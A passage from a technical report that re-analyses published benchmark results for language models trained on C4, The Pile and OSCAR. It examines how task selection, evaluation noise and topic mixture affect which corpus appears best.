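| Mean (sum ÷ 6) | 58.18 | 57.76 | 56.13 |

This is the RefinedWeb order, from models that BigScience had trained before RefinedWeb existed. The gaps are close too:

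| Gap in points | BigScience models, six tasks | RefinedWeb study, 1B | RefinedWeb study, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 over The Pile | 2.05 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| C4 over OSCAR | 0.42 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| OSCAR over The Pile | 1.63 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

(The RefinedWeb columns use OSCAR 21.09.)

The choice of tasks explains the different ranking. They include four of the six tasks where C4 beat The Pile by the most in the BigScience study, and none of the five where The Pile beat C4 by the most. The resulting gap is large compared with the effect of more training. After 250 billion tokens, BigScience's Pile model averages 57.7 on the later study's six tasks, which is still below the C4 model's average after 112 billion.

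Penedo and colleagues don't say how they combined the two parts of ARC or whether they used length-normalised accuracy, but the order remains C4, OSCAR, The Pile under three alternative calculations. Counting ARC Easy and ARC Challenge as separate tasks gives 55.6 for C4, 55.3 for OSCAR and 53.9 for The Pile. Using normalised accuracy wherever a task has it gives 58.8, 57.6 and 56.2. Dropping BoolQ, a questionable inclusion because all three models fall short of its majority-class score, gives 58.9, 58.0 and 57.0.

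Changing the tasks is therefore enough to turn the BigScience result into the RefinedWeb result. This is better evidence than removing single tasks, as in the previous section, because those tasks were chosen after looking at the scores, whereas another team had fixed this task list for its own purposes.

The other differences may still have had an effect. A shorter run might have lowered The Pile's scores while ALiBi raised them by a similar amount, leaving the re-averaged scores the same. The reverse test, averaging the RefinedWeb study's own small models over BigScience's 25 tasks, can't be done from the published results because Penedo and colleagues reported only averages for those runs. However, they also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens of The Pile and found that it performed in line with BigScience's Pile model, so their software probably didn't lower The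 Pile's scores.

### Six tasks or four?

It is unclear which tasks the published RefinedWeb averages cover. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) reprinted the same fourteen scores, down to the decimal, but attributed them to a set of tasks that its own table lists as only HellaSwag, PIQA, ARC and SciQ. WinoGrande and BoolQ are missing. An average over four tasks is unlikely to match an average over six for every corpus and both model sizes, so one of the descriptions is presumably wrong.

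The published averages more likely cover six tasks than four. Penedo and colleagues mark six tasks in their table and write "6 tasks" in the text, and the conference version repeats both details. The BigScience models' scores are weak further evidence. Over the four tasks, these models average 59.5 for C4, 58.4 for OSCAR and 57.8 for The Pile, so OSCAR leads The Pile by only 0.6 points. The published gap between OSCAR and The Pile is 1.6 points for the 1B models and 1.2 for the 3B models, which is closer to the gap over the six tasks. C4 ranks first and The Pile last on both sets of tasks, so the explanation for why the studies disagree holds for either set.

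### How the task list picks the winner

Penedo and colleagues used the six tasks only for their small experiments. For comparisons with other groups' models they had three other lists, which they called "core", "main" and "ext". Applying each of their lists to the same three BigScience models gives three different winners:

| Tasks averaged | C4 | OSCAR v1 | The Pile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
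| BigScience's 25 accuracies | 42.77 | 41.72 | 42.79 | The Pile |
| RefinedWeb's six small-model tasks | 58.18 | 57.76 | 56.13 | C4 |
| The same six plus LAMBADA | 56.57 | 56.38 | 56.24 | C4 |
| RefinedWeb's "core" list (6 tasks) | 46.82 | 46.18 | 46.15 | C4 |
| RefinedWeb's "main" list (9 of 12 tasks) | 50.63 | 51.01 | 50.69 | OSCAR |
| RefinedWeb's "ext" list (14 of 16 tasks) | 47.41 | 46.68 | 47.65 | The Pile |

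(BigScience did not test its models on the missing tasks. ARC counts as one task in every row except the first.)

OSCAR's win on the "main" list deserves little weight because it depends on BoolQ and RTE, where the model trained on OSCAR does no better, or barely better, than a program that always gives the same answer. Still, a researcher who had chosen that list in advance would have reported OSCAR's win as the result.

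C4's lead on the six-task list comes from which tasks were chosen among those that small models can do. Penedo and colleagues chose tasks with consistent performance at small scale, and the BigScience models can do all of them except BoolQ and ARC Challenge. But leaving out tasks that are too hard for small models does not by itself favour C4. On the ten BigScience tasks that at least one of the three models could clearly do, The Pile averages 54.2, C4 53.1 and OSCAR 51.6. Without SST, whose scores are unstable, The Pile still leads C4 by 0.4 points.

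LAMBADA makes the largest difference. The Pile's model beats C4's by ten points on this task, and adding it to the six cuts C4's lead from 2.05 points to 0.33. Including LAMBADA would also have been reasonable. Almazrouei and colleagues describe how the Falcon team measured more than 50 tasks on 15 models trained on parts of The Pile, looking for tasks with reasonable scores and little variation between runs. The team's low-variance list had only three tasks: LAMBADA, HellaSwag and PIQA.

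Nothing suggests that the team left LAMBADA out to hurt The Pile. Almazrouei and colleagues attribute the differences between most of their lists to "individual preferences at the time of the experiments". That is probably a common reason, but here those preferences affected the scores by more than the gap between the corpora.

The effect also appears in the RefinedWeb study's experiments. In an appendix, Penedo and colleagues report average scores on LAMBADA, PIQA and HellaSwag for 1B models trained on 30 billion tokens. The average is 43.7 for The Pile and 43.5 for filtered RefinedWeb without deduplication. On the six-task list, the same kind of filtered text beat The Pile by 0.9 points. The appendix runs used an earlier version of RefinedWeb, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the shift is in the direction that including LAMBADA would produce. The Pile also ranks first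 among the BigScience models on these three tasks, with 54.5 against 54.1 for C4 and 53.4 for OSCAR.

### How far the case against curation goes

Whether C4 beats The Pile depends on the tasks, but RefinedWeb's lead over The Pile depends less on them. Fully cleaned RefinedWeb averaged 47.1 on LAMBADA, PIQA and HellaSwag, 3.4 points above The Pile, even though LAMBADA makes up a third of that average. Penedo and colleagues also trained two 1.3-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens each, one on RefinedWeb and one on The Pile, and RefinedWeb scored higher on the "ext" list as well. Among the BigScience models, The Pile had scored higher on that list than both older crawls.

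RefinedWeb's scores are good evidence that a corpus needs no curated sources to do well on general English benchmarks. They are weaker evidence about whether curated sources help or hurt, because RefinedWeb also had much stricter filtering and deduplication than The Pile. When Penedo and colleagues put The Pile through their own cleaning software, it trailed RefinedWeb by 1.0 point in the 1B comparison, down from 2.8. RefinedWeb is also not clearly better than C4, which it leads by 0.5 and 0.2 points. Almazrouei and colleagues estimated the noise in the scores and called that gap inconclusive. RefinedWeb's practical advantage over C4 was that, at about 5 trillion tokens, it was large enough for the Falcon models.

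Both teams also limited the claim to natural language tasks. Penedo and colleagues first wrote that cleaned web data could match "the performance of models trained on curated data", then added this restriction in the conference version of their paper. They did not expect web text alone to produce strong results in programming or mathematics, and advised developers to add a code corpus. Almazrouei and colleagues likewise expected The Pile to give the best results on code. They named their small models and short training runs as a second limitation, though they guessed that larger models would gain even more from deduplication.

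Penedo and colleagues were more hopeful about technical subjects. They reported that models trained on RefinedWeb did better on PubMedQA than models trained on The Pile, even though The Pile includes PubMed's papers and RefinedWeb excludes them. But at small scale, PubMedQA is a poor test of how well a corpus teaches technical subjects, because BigScience's C4 and Pile models barely did better on it than giving the same answer to every question.

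## How large are the gaps compared with noise?

If researchers train the same model twice on the same corpus, the two copies get slightly different benchmark scores. A gap between two corpora is evidence about the text only if it is larger than such accidental differences. They have three sources:

- Item-sampling error comes from the test. A benchmark has a limited number of questions, and another set of equally hard questions would give a slightly different score.
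- Seed noise comes from training. Two runs on one corpus end up with different scores if they start from different random parameters or go through the text in a different order.
- Checkpoint noise appears within a single run, as the score rises and falls between nearby saved states of the model.

Le Scao and colleagues trained one model per corpus in the BigScience study. Their scores are enough to estimate the error from testing on a limited sample of questions, but measuring the noise from training requires repeated runs or many checkpoints, which other teams have published. The error estimates below are new calculations from published scores unless a source is named.

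### Would different questions change the ranking?

Suppose a model would correctly answer a share p of all the questions that could have been on a test. Its accuracy on a random sample of n questions then has a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n).

The measured score falls within one standard error of the model's true accuracy about two-thirds of the time, and within two about 95% of the time. BigScience's model trained on The Pile scored 69.3% on PIQA, which has 1,838 questions, so the score's standard error is √(0.693 × 0.307 ÷ 1,838) = 0.011, or 1.1 points.

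For an average over K tasks with separate questions, the errors partly cancel:

SE of the average = √(SE₁² + SE₂² + … + SE_K²) ÷ K.

The errors of the individual tasks differ by a factor of ten, because the tests differ so much in length:

| Task | Questions | The Pile's score | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSC | 104 | 36.5 | 4.7 |
| RTE | 277 | 56.3 | 3.0 |
| MRPC | 408 | 68.4 | 2.3 |
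| OpenBookQA | 500 | 19.0 | 1.8 |
| SST | 872 | 75.3 | 1.5 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 69.3 | 1.1 |
| LAMBADA | 5,153 | 56.9 | 0.7 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 37.4 | 0.5 |

The average over all 25 tasks has a standard error of about 0.4 points. This figure depends little on the exact accuracies. The standard error is largest at 50% accuracy, and scoring 50% on every task would make it 0.40 points.

About half of the variance comes from two tests, WSC and COPA, which have 204 questions between them. Dropping both would reduce the error to about 0.3 points, even though the average would then cover fewer tasks. HellaSwag's 10,042 questions contribute less than 1% of the variance.

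Both scores are uncertain, so the difference between them has a larger standard error than either score alone. If we treat the two errors as independent, it is √2 times as large, or about 0.5 points. The Pile leads C4 by 0.02 points, or about 0.04 standard errors. C4 leads OSCAR by 1.05 points, or about two standard errors, which is roughly the threshold researchers usually use for significance.

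### Why a paired test is sharper

The errors of two models are not really independent, because both models answered the same questions. If a test happens to contain many easy questions, both scores go up and the difference barely changes. A paired test takes advantage of this by looking only at the questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. If the first model alone is right on b questions and the second alone on c, then

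difference = (b − c) ÷ n

SE of the difference = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n.

The paraphrase test MRPC is a rare case where we can make a paired comparison from BigScience's published scores, because we can work out from them how the models answered. C4's model said "yes" to all or nearly all of the 408 pairs. OSCAR's model said "no" to 123 of them, wrongly in 81 cases and correctly in 42. So only C4's model was right on 81 pairs (b), only OSCAR's was right on 42 (c), and C4 leads by 9.6 points. The standard error of this lead is 3.4 points by the unpaired formula and 2.7 by the paired one, so pairing raises the lead from 2.9 standard errors to 3.6.

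The gain from a paired comparison can be much larger. The C4 and Pile models each output "yes" for at least 406 of the 408 pairs, so they disagree on at most four. The standard error of the difference between their scores is 3.3 points with the unpaired formula and at most 0.5 points with the paired one.

A paired test over all 25 tasks would need each model's answer to every question. If pairing halved the overall error to 0.26 points, C4's lead over OSCAR would grow to four standard errors, but The Pile's lead over C4 would still be less than a tenth of a standard error.

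Even a large paired difference can mislead. On MRPC, C4's lead is 3.6 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to which sentence pairs are in the test set. But the lead comes only from C4's model answering "yes" more often. The paired comparison shows that these two trained models behave differently, but not whether a second model trained on C4 would also answer "yes" more often.

### One model, three very different scores

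Scores can change a lot within a single training run. In BigScience's run on The Pile, the model scored 75.3% on SST, a film-review test, after 112 billion tokens, 72.1% after 250 billion and 50.1% after 300 billion.

The questions were the same each time, and the last drop, of 22 points, is about ten times the unpaired standard error, so the limited number of questions can't explain it. These checkpoints are 50 billion tokens or more apart, much further than the ones researchers normally use to measure checkpoint noise, so some of the change could be lasting. But the model's average over the other 24 tasks rose from 41.9% to 43.2% between 250 and 300 billion tokens, so it was not getting worse in general. A more likely explanation is a small shift in the model's bias towards one of the two answers.

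The 22-point drop lowered the 25-task average by 0.88 points, more than 40 times The Pile's lead over C4. It could also have changed the study's conclusion about OSCAR. If the model had scored 50.1% on SST after 112 billion tokens, its average would have been 41.78%, almost the same as OSCAR's 41.72%.

### Five runs on C4 and five on OSCAR

The best direct evidence on seed noise for these corpora comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), a study of what happens when developers run out of text and have to repeat it. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models with 2.8 billion parameters on 55 billion tokens of C4 or OSCAR, using the GPT-2 architecture and tokenizer, and repeated each run with five random seeds.

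They tested each model on 19 tasks, with zero to five worked examples in the prompt, and averaged the six scores per task. They then rescaled the scores so that random guessing gives 0 and a perfect score gives 100:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − chance level) ÷ (100 − chance level).

A rescaled HellaSwag score of 24.7 corresponds to an accuracy of 43.5%, because chance accuracy is 25%. Rescaling also enlarges differences, so one point of accuracy becomes 1.33 rescaled points on a four-option task and 2 on a two-option task.

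The table shows the results for models that saw each token once. The last column is the gap divided by the combined spread of the two sets of runs, √(s₁² + s₂²).

| Task | C4 | OSCAR | C4 minus OSCAR | Gap ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 24.7 ± 0.3 | 16.3 ± 0.1 | +8.4 | 27 |
| StoryCloze (pick the right ending) | 58.7 ± 0.2 | 52.8 ± 0.3 | +5.9 | 16 |
| ARC Easy | 44.5 ± 0.5 | 39.7 ± 0.3 | +4.8 | 8 |
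| PIQA | 47.9 ± 0.6 | 41.2 ± 0.7 | +6.7 | 7 |
| WinoGrande | 11.6 ± 0.8 | 5.8 ± 0.9 | +5.8 | 5 |
| COPA | 49.7 ± 3.5 | 42.7 ± 2.2 | +7.0 | 1.7 |
| BoolQ | 18.8 ± 3.4 | 12.8 ± 4.4 | +6.0 | 1.1 |
| RTE | 5.1 ± 4.0 | 3.9 ± 1.1 | +1.2 | 0.3 |
| SciQ | 83.2 ± 0.6 | 83.2 ± 0.6 | 0.0 | 0 |
| WebNLG (turn data into sentences) | 5.3 ± 0.1 | 8.8 ± 0.4 | −3.5 | 8 |
| bAbI (puzzles about short stories) | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 15.5 ± 1.0 | −15.5 | 16 |
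| Average of all 19 tasks | 20.9 ± 0.4 | 19.4 ± 0.5 | +1.5 | 2.3 |

C4 leads by about six rescaled points on both BoolQ and WinoGrande, but only the WinoGrande gap is well outside the noise. A researcher with a single run per corpus couldn't tell which of the two gaps was reliable.

Adding more questions would not eliminate the noise in BoolQ scores. Their spread between runs is 3.4 to 4.4 rescaled points, or about 2 points of accuracy, which is roughly twice the item-sampling error of a test with 3,000 questions. On HellaSwag, the spread between runs is only about 0.2 points of accuracy, less than the item-sampling error, because all the runs were tested on the same questions.

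It is unclear whether the ± values are standard errors or standard deviations. Muennighoff and colleagues call them standard errors in their table captions, but in a figure in the same paper they describe the spread over five seeds as a standard deviation. C4's overall lead of 1.5 is 2.3 standard errors if the ± values are standard errors, but 5.2 if they are standard deviations, because each average over five runs would then be more precise than the ± suggests.

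The rest of the experiment makes chance an unlikely explanation under either reading. Muennighoff and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter models with eight different amounts of unique text, from the full 55 billion tokens down to 1.25 billion tokens repeated 44 times. They did the same with 4.2-billion-parameter models, again with five seeds each. C4 has the higher average in all sixteen comparisons, by between 0.9 and 2.4 rescaled points. The comparisons aren't independent, because the runs reused some of the same text, but noise alone would be unlikely to put C4 ahead every time.

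The size of the lead depends heavily on which tasks are included. The models trained on C4 scored zero on bAbI, which lowers C4's average by 0.8 points. Without bAbI, C4 leads by 2.4 points. C4 leads by 3.6 points on the 14 tasks scored by accuracy, while OSCAR leads by 4.6 on the other five, four of which involve writing text.

The size of C4's lead over OSCAR also depends on the experiment. On HellaSwag, it is 6.3 points of accuracy in Muennighoff and colleagues' study but 1.8 in the BigScience study. Noise can't explain that difference, since the item-sampling error of BigScience's gap is about 0.7 points and the spread between runs is smaller. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a larger model on fewer tokens than BigScience did, and included worked examples in most prompts.

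They may also have used a different release of OSCAR. They report that 94 billion tokens were 31% of their OSCAR corpus, so the full corpus had about 300 billion. The English part of release 22.01 is larger, at 476 billion tokens. The deduplicated version of either the 2019 release or release 21.09 would fit.

### When a single run goes wrong

The results for the larger models in this experiment also show how misleading one run can be. After a single pass over C4, the 4.2-billion-parameter models scored 27.8 ± 4.8 on HellaSwag. Models trained on half as much unique text, seen twice, scored 30.2 ± 0.5. The single-pass scores also varied much more on SciQ and StoryCloze. Most likely, one of the five runs went badly and pulled down the average. If that had been the only run, C4 would have looked much worse than it is.

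A very short test can also swing an average. Muennighoff and colleagues trained their largest models, with 8.7 billion parameters, only once per setting. The average score for C4 fell from 26.3 with two passes over the text to 24.3 with three, then rose to 26.8 with four. CB, a 56-question test of whether one statement follows from another, accounts for 1.5 of the 2.0 points lost. Its rescaled score fell from 12.9 to −15.2, then rose to 17.9.

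### How the Falcon team estimated its noise

The RefinedWeb comparison, in which C4 scored well above The Pile, had one run per corpus and model size. But the 15 models that Almazrouei and colleagues used to choose their tasks also show how much scores vary by chance. Five differed only in the random seed, and the team used these to judge changes in architecture. To judge changes in the data, they used the other ten, which were trained on different subsets of The Pile in a different order.

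The second kind of repetition suits corpus comparisons better because a short run uses only a sample of a corpus, and another sample would give a slightly different model. From these ten runs, the team estimated a standard deviation of 0.69 points for the average score in its web-data comparison.

Almazrouei and colleagues compare the gaps directly with this figure, calling differences of 0.69 points "likely" and differences of 1.38 "very likely". That is somewhat generous. If 0.69 is the standard deviation of a single score, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.69, or 0.98 points. The gaps then look like this:

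| Gap | 1B models | ÷ 0.98 | 3B models | ÷ 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 over The Pile | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| C4 over OSCAR 21.09 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| OSCAR 21.09 over The Pile | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| C4 over OSCAR 22.01 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| The Pile over OSCAR 22.01 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

C4's lead over The Pile is borderline at each model size, but the two sizes together are stronger evidence, because chance would have to produce a C4 lead twice. The two gaps average 2.0 points. Averaging two independent differences brings the noise back down from 0.98 to 0.69 points, so the average lead is 2.9 times the noise. In a third pair, from BigScience, C4 leads by 2.05 points on the same six tasks.

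The standard deviation of 0.69 points is uncertain because it comes from only ten runs. It could easily be off by a quarter, and its 95% interval is about 0.5 to 1.3 points. The team measured it only on The Pile, so runs on C4 or OSCAR could vary more or less. It may also describe an average over four tasks, while the published scores probably include WinoGrande and BoolQ as well, and BoolQ is one of the noisier tests.

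Adding tasks doesn't always make an average steadier. In another experiment, the same team reports a standard deviation of 1.0 points for a nine-task average that includes BoolQ and COPA, compared with 0.5 points for the average of LAMBADA, HellaSwag and PIQA alone.

### Which benchmarks can tell corpora apart?

Low noise alone doesn't make a benchmark useful, since a test on which every model scores 25% has almost no noise. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, therefore measured two properties of each benchmark. The noise is how much one model's score varies over its last few checkpoints:

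noise = standard deviation of the last n checkpoint scores ÷ their mean.

The signal is how far apart different models are:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ mean score of all models.

The signal-to-noise ratio is signal divided by noise. In one comparison, CommonsenseQA and MMLU had almost the same signal, 0.056 and 0.054, but the noise was 0.010 for CommonsenseQA and 0.004 for MMLU, which gives ratios of about 6 and 14. The models' scores were spread out about equally on both tests, but MMLU separated the models more reliably because its scores were less noisy.

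Checkpoint noise is easier to measure than seed noise because developers already save checkpoints, while measuring seed noise requires training the model again. To test whether checkpoint noise can be used to estimate seed noise, Heineman and colleagues trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models on the same corpus. Ten differed in their random starting parameters and ten in the order of the text. Across benchmarks, checkpoint noise correlated strongly with the variation between these runs, with an R² of 0.82 for different starting parameters and 0.86 for different data orders.

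One run is therefore enough to find out which benchmarks are noisy, but not to compare two corpora. If a model settles at a low score on some task by chance, its checkpoints will have similar scores and the noise will look small.

The researchers then calculated the ratio for 1-billion-parameter models trained on 25 different corpora, from the DataDecide collection, for 100 billion tokens each. They did so for each benchmark's usual score, such as accuracy, and for bits per byte on the correct answer:

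| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 27.9 | 61.8 |
| ARC Easy | 21.0 | 64.6 |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 |
| ARC Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 |
| WinoGrande | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 2.1 | 24.2 |
| Average of 30 tasks | 10.0 | 31.5 |

TriviaQA and ARC Easy separate corpora best among these tasks when scored the usual way. They also separate them better than the 30-task average does, so Heineman and colleagues suggest that developers sometimes compare models on a single reliable task instead of an average.

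The signal is the distance between the best and the worst of 25 corpora, so two particular corpora can still be hard to tell apart when the ratio is high. On PIQA, the best and worst are 4.2 standard deviations apart. If the other 23 were evenly spaced between them, neighbouring corpora would be less than 0.2 standard deviations apart. Researchers can therefore use PIQA to identify a very poor corpus, but not to rank similar ones. On ARC Easy, neighbours would still be less than one standard deviation apart.

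The ratio also depends on which corpora are compared. PIQA ranks low here, but it clearly separated C4 from OSCAR in Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, where the gap was large and each score was averaged over several prompts.

### Three ways to reduce the noise

Heineman and colleagues tested three remedies and judged them mainly by decision accuracy, the share of corpus pairs for which the higher-scoring corpus is the same in small models as in larger ones.

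The first remedy is to keep only the parts of a benchmark with the best signal-to-noise ratios. For MMLU, using only 16 of the 57 subjects gave a better ratio than the full test and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. The researchers suspected that the discarded subjects contain more faulty questions. Of 20 subjects with errors in at least 5% of their questions, ten were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios, but this is weak support because about seven would be expected by chance.

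Adding questions, by contrast, often helps little, because it reduces item-sampling error but not the noise from training. For some benchmarks the benefit levelled off after about 1,000 questions. A subset of 1,000 ARC Easy questions predicted rankings better than the full MMLU did. The largest test in the study, with about 33,000 computer-generated questions, had the highest checkpoint noise of the six benchmarks the researchers examined this way.

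The second remedy is to average a model's scores over its last few checkpoints. For the 30-task average, doing this for both the small and the large models raised decision accuracy from 62% to 77% with the usual scores, and from 69% to 71% with bits per byte. Averaging takes little extra compute, and it might have softened a sudden drop like the one on SST. It reduces only one of several sources of noise, as Heineman and colleagues point out, so a run that went badly from the start would still score poorly.

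The third remedy is to replace accuracy with bits per byte on the correct answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 51% and the wrong one 49%. If a little more training reverses those figures, the model's answer goes from right to wrong, but its bits per byte hardly change. Switching to bits per byte improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks. The signal-to-noise ratio rose especially sharply on tasks that small models can barely do, such as the programming test MBPP, where it went from 2.0 to 41.8.

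When corpora are compared, similarity in writing style can distort bits per byte, and it affects accuracy less. A model can assign a higher probability to an answer simply because its training text was written in a similar style. Almazrouei and colleagues found a similar problem when they measured how well models predicted the text of The Pile. In their data experiments, the results mostly reflected differences in formatting, not content, so they used these measurements only to compare architectures. A lower score in bits per byte may therefore reflect familiarity with a style even when it is very reproducible.

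### Which gaps are larger than the noise?

The final table divides each gap by an estimate of the noise. BigScience has no repeated runs, so the table uses 0.98 points, the noise that the Falcon team's estimate implies for a comparison of two single runs. That is probably too low for BigScience, whose average includes SST and several other unstable tasks. For the RefinedWeb study, the table uses the average gap over the two model sizes and a noise of 0.69 points. For Muennighoff and colleagues, it shows results under both possible readings of their ± values.

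A gap counts as clear if it is more than 2.3 times the noise, roughly the usual 5% threshold when the noise is estimated from ten runs. It counts as absent if it is less than half the noise, and as doubtful in between. "Absent" means only that the experiment detected no gap. With noise of 0.98 points, BigScience could easily have missed a true difference of a point or more between C4 and The Pile. These ratios cover only training noise measured on a fixed set of questions, and including item-sampling error would make them somewhat smaller.

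| Corpora | Comparison | Leader and gap | Gap ÷ noise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 and The Pile | BigScience, 25 tasks | The Pile, 0.02 | 0.02 | absent |
| C4 and The Pile | RefinedWeb study | C4, 2.0 | 2.9 | clear |
| C4 and OSCAR v1 | BigScience, 25 tasks | C4, 1.05 | 1.1 | doubtful |
| C4 and OSCAR 21.09 | RefinedWeb study | C4, 0.6 | 0.9 | doubtful |
| C4 and OSCAR, release uncertain | Muennighoff and colleagues, 19 tasks | C4, 1.5 (rescaled) | 2.3 or 5.2 | clear, given the repeated wins |
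| C4 and OSCAR 22.01 | RefinedWeb study | C4, 3.35 | 4.9 | clear |
| The Pile and OSCAR v1 | BigScience, 25 tasks | The Pile, 1.07 | 1.1 | doubtful |
| The Pile and OSCAR 21.09 | RefinedWeb study | OSCAR, 1.4 | 2.0 | doubtful |
| The Pile and OSCAR 22.01 | RefinedWeb study | The Pile, 1.35 | 2.0 | doubtful |

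## Which abilities does each corpus favour?

In the BigScience study, the model trained on The Pile beat the C4 model by ten points on LAMBADA but lost to it by almost five on HellaSwag. This is probably because the corpora contain different kinds of text, and noise is an unlikely cause. Most of the scores depend on the probabilities a model assigns to the answers, which are higher for text that resembles its training data. A corpus full of recipes and repair guides trains a model to continue descriptions of everyday activities, which is what HellaSwag requires.

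The trade-off exists because the number of training tokens is fixed. In a run of 112 billion tokens, each token from a court opinion takes a place that could have gone to one from a repair guide. A corpus can therefore raise one score and lower another even if it contains no bad text.

### Where the benchmarks get their text

The table compares the sources of four benchmarks with similar text in the corpora. The shares of The Pile were calculated for this report by adding up its published weights.

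| Benchmark | Source of its text | Similar text in the corpora | BigScience result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | WikiHow guides and video captions | web pages: all of C4 and OSCAR, 28% of The Pile | C4 leads The Pile by 4.8 |
| LAMBADA | novels | books: 15% of The Pile | The Pile leads C4 by 10.0 |
| SciQ | science textbooks | research papers: 26% of The Pile | The Pile leads C4 by 1.3 |
| PubMedQA | biomedical papers | biomedical papers and abstracts: 17% of The Pile | C4 leads The Pile by 1.0 |

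The model whose pretraining corpus better matches the benchmark scores higher on HellaSwag and LAMBADA. It also leads on SciQ, but by less than the item-sampling error of a 1,000-question test. It does not lead on PubMedQA, although neither model does much better on that test than it would by always answering "yes".

A match of this kind is only a conjecture, since people can find a plausible explanation for almost any result after seeing it. BigScience published one HellaSwag score covering both the WikiHow questions and the video captions, so we can't tell whether C4's advantage comes from the WikiHow questions. *HellaSwag* (2019), which introduced the test, reports that the WikiHow part was much harder for machines than the video captions. BERT-Large, a strong model at the time, scored 45% on the WikiHow part, and people scored 96.5%.

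Formatting may matter as well as subject. In Muennighoff and colleagues' study, the C4 models scored zero on the bAbI puzzles, where most answers are a single word. C4's cleaning rules delete every line with fewer than three words, so the models were not trained on lines that short. This could explain the zero, but it is also a conjecture.

### Experiments that change the mixture of topics

Experiments support this for HellaSwag and for science questions. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials and academic writing. They trained 512 models with 50 million parameters each on different mixtures of the topics, and another 512 on different mixtures of the formats. They used the results to predict which mixture would lead a model to assign the highest probability to the correct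 answers on each test.

The best predicted mixtures for MMLU and HellaSwag were very different. The MMLU mixture had much more science and technology, followed by history and health, and more academic writing and question-and-answer forums. The HellaSwag mixture had more pages on home and hobbies and on fashion and beauty, and many more tutorials.

To test the predictions, the researchers trained 1-billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens each, using data mixtures meant to raise scores on both tests at once. They also tried FineWeb-Edu, a filter that keeps the pages a classifier rates as most educational.

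| Training text | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC Easy | ARC Challenge | Average of 9 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned Common Crawl | 30.3 | 57.5 | 71.3 | 62.2 | 34.0 | 51.6 |
| New topic mixture | 31.4 | 56.2 | 72.1 | 70.3 | 40.6 | 53.7 |
| New format mixture | 31.7 | 60.9 | 74.1 | 65.8 | 35.9 | 53.4 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 34.3 | 56.0 | 69.9 | 71.9 | 42.3 | 54.2 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter with new topic and format mixture | 34.2 | 62.5 | 73.3 | 72.2 | 43.3 | 56.2 |

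The filter raised ARC Easy by almost ten points and lowered HellaSwag by 1.5. The drop may be partly noise, but the 6.5-point rise in the last row is too large for that. For that row, the researchers kept the same filter and changed only how much text it took from each topic and format, which suggests that the filter had been removing pages that help with HellaSwag.

Wettig and colleagues also measured the proportions of topics and formats in the filtered text, then drew unfiltered pages at random in those proportions. This recovered 84% of the filter's gain in the average score, so much of what looked like better quality was a different mix of topics and formats.

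Benchmark scores for models trained on The Pile also depend on how its 22 sources are weighted. In *RegMix* (2024), models trained on different mixtures of The Pile's sources scored from 33% to 43% on HellaSwag.

A third study, *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), includes both The Pile and OSCAR. Researchers trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each corpus, including a new one they built from openly licensed text. The new corpus gave the best scores on MMLU and ARC, but did significantly worse than The Pile, OSCAR and the newer web corpus FineWeb on HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonsenseQA. OSCAR's lead on these three benchmarks is notable because it has had relatively little filtering, though even a rough crawl contains plenty of text on everyday subjects.

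Scientific text can't fully explain the high scores on MMLU and ARC, although the researchers suggested it as a possible cause. Research papers make up about 34% of their mixture, a figure calculated for this report from the published weights, but also 26% of The Pile, which did worse on both tests. And in the BigScience study, The Pile led C4 on ARC by only half a point. Papers written for specialists may teach a model little of the school science that ARC covers.

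### What the original Pile experiment measured

When Gao and colleagues released The Pile in 2020, they used models of 1.3 billion parameters to compare it with two web corpora: a sample of raw Common Crawl filtered only for English, and the English part of CC-100. CC-100 consists of Common Crawl text cleaned by comparing each page with Wikipedia. The researchers removed passages that overlapped with the tests, then cut each corpus to about 40 GB.

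The models trained on The Pile and CC-100 did about equally well on LAMBADA, scoring 50.1% and 49.7%, while the model trained on raw Common Crawl scored 43.8%. The 0.4-point difference between The Pile and CC-100 is less than half its item-sampling error. CC-100 did slightly better on perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the correct word a higher probability, at 11.8 against 12.8.

The same models differed enormously in how well they predicted unseen text from The Pile's own sources. The figures are in bits per byte, so lower is better:

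| Test text | The Pile | CC-100 | Raw Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Pile-CC) | 1.00 | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Books (Books3) | 1.07 | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| US court opinions (FreeLaw) | 0.70 | 1.02 | 0.95 |
| Biomedical papers (PubMed Central) | 0.63 | 1.13 | 0.91 |
| Research papers (ArXiv) | 0.79 | 1.82 | 1.26 |
| Source code (GitHub) | 0.56 | 1.65 | 0.93 |
| Mathematics problems (DM Mathematics) | 1.52 | 3.18 | 2.62 |

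Bits per byte can be read as a compression rate. The Pile model would compress 1,000 bytes of code to about 70 bytes, compared with about 206 for the CC-100 model. On ordinary web pages, the two models differ by less than a tenth.

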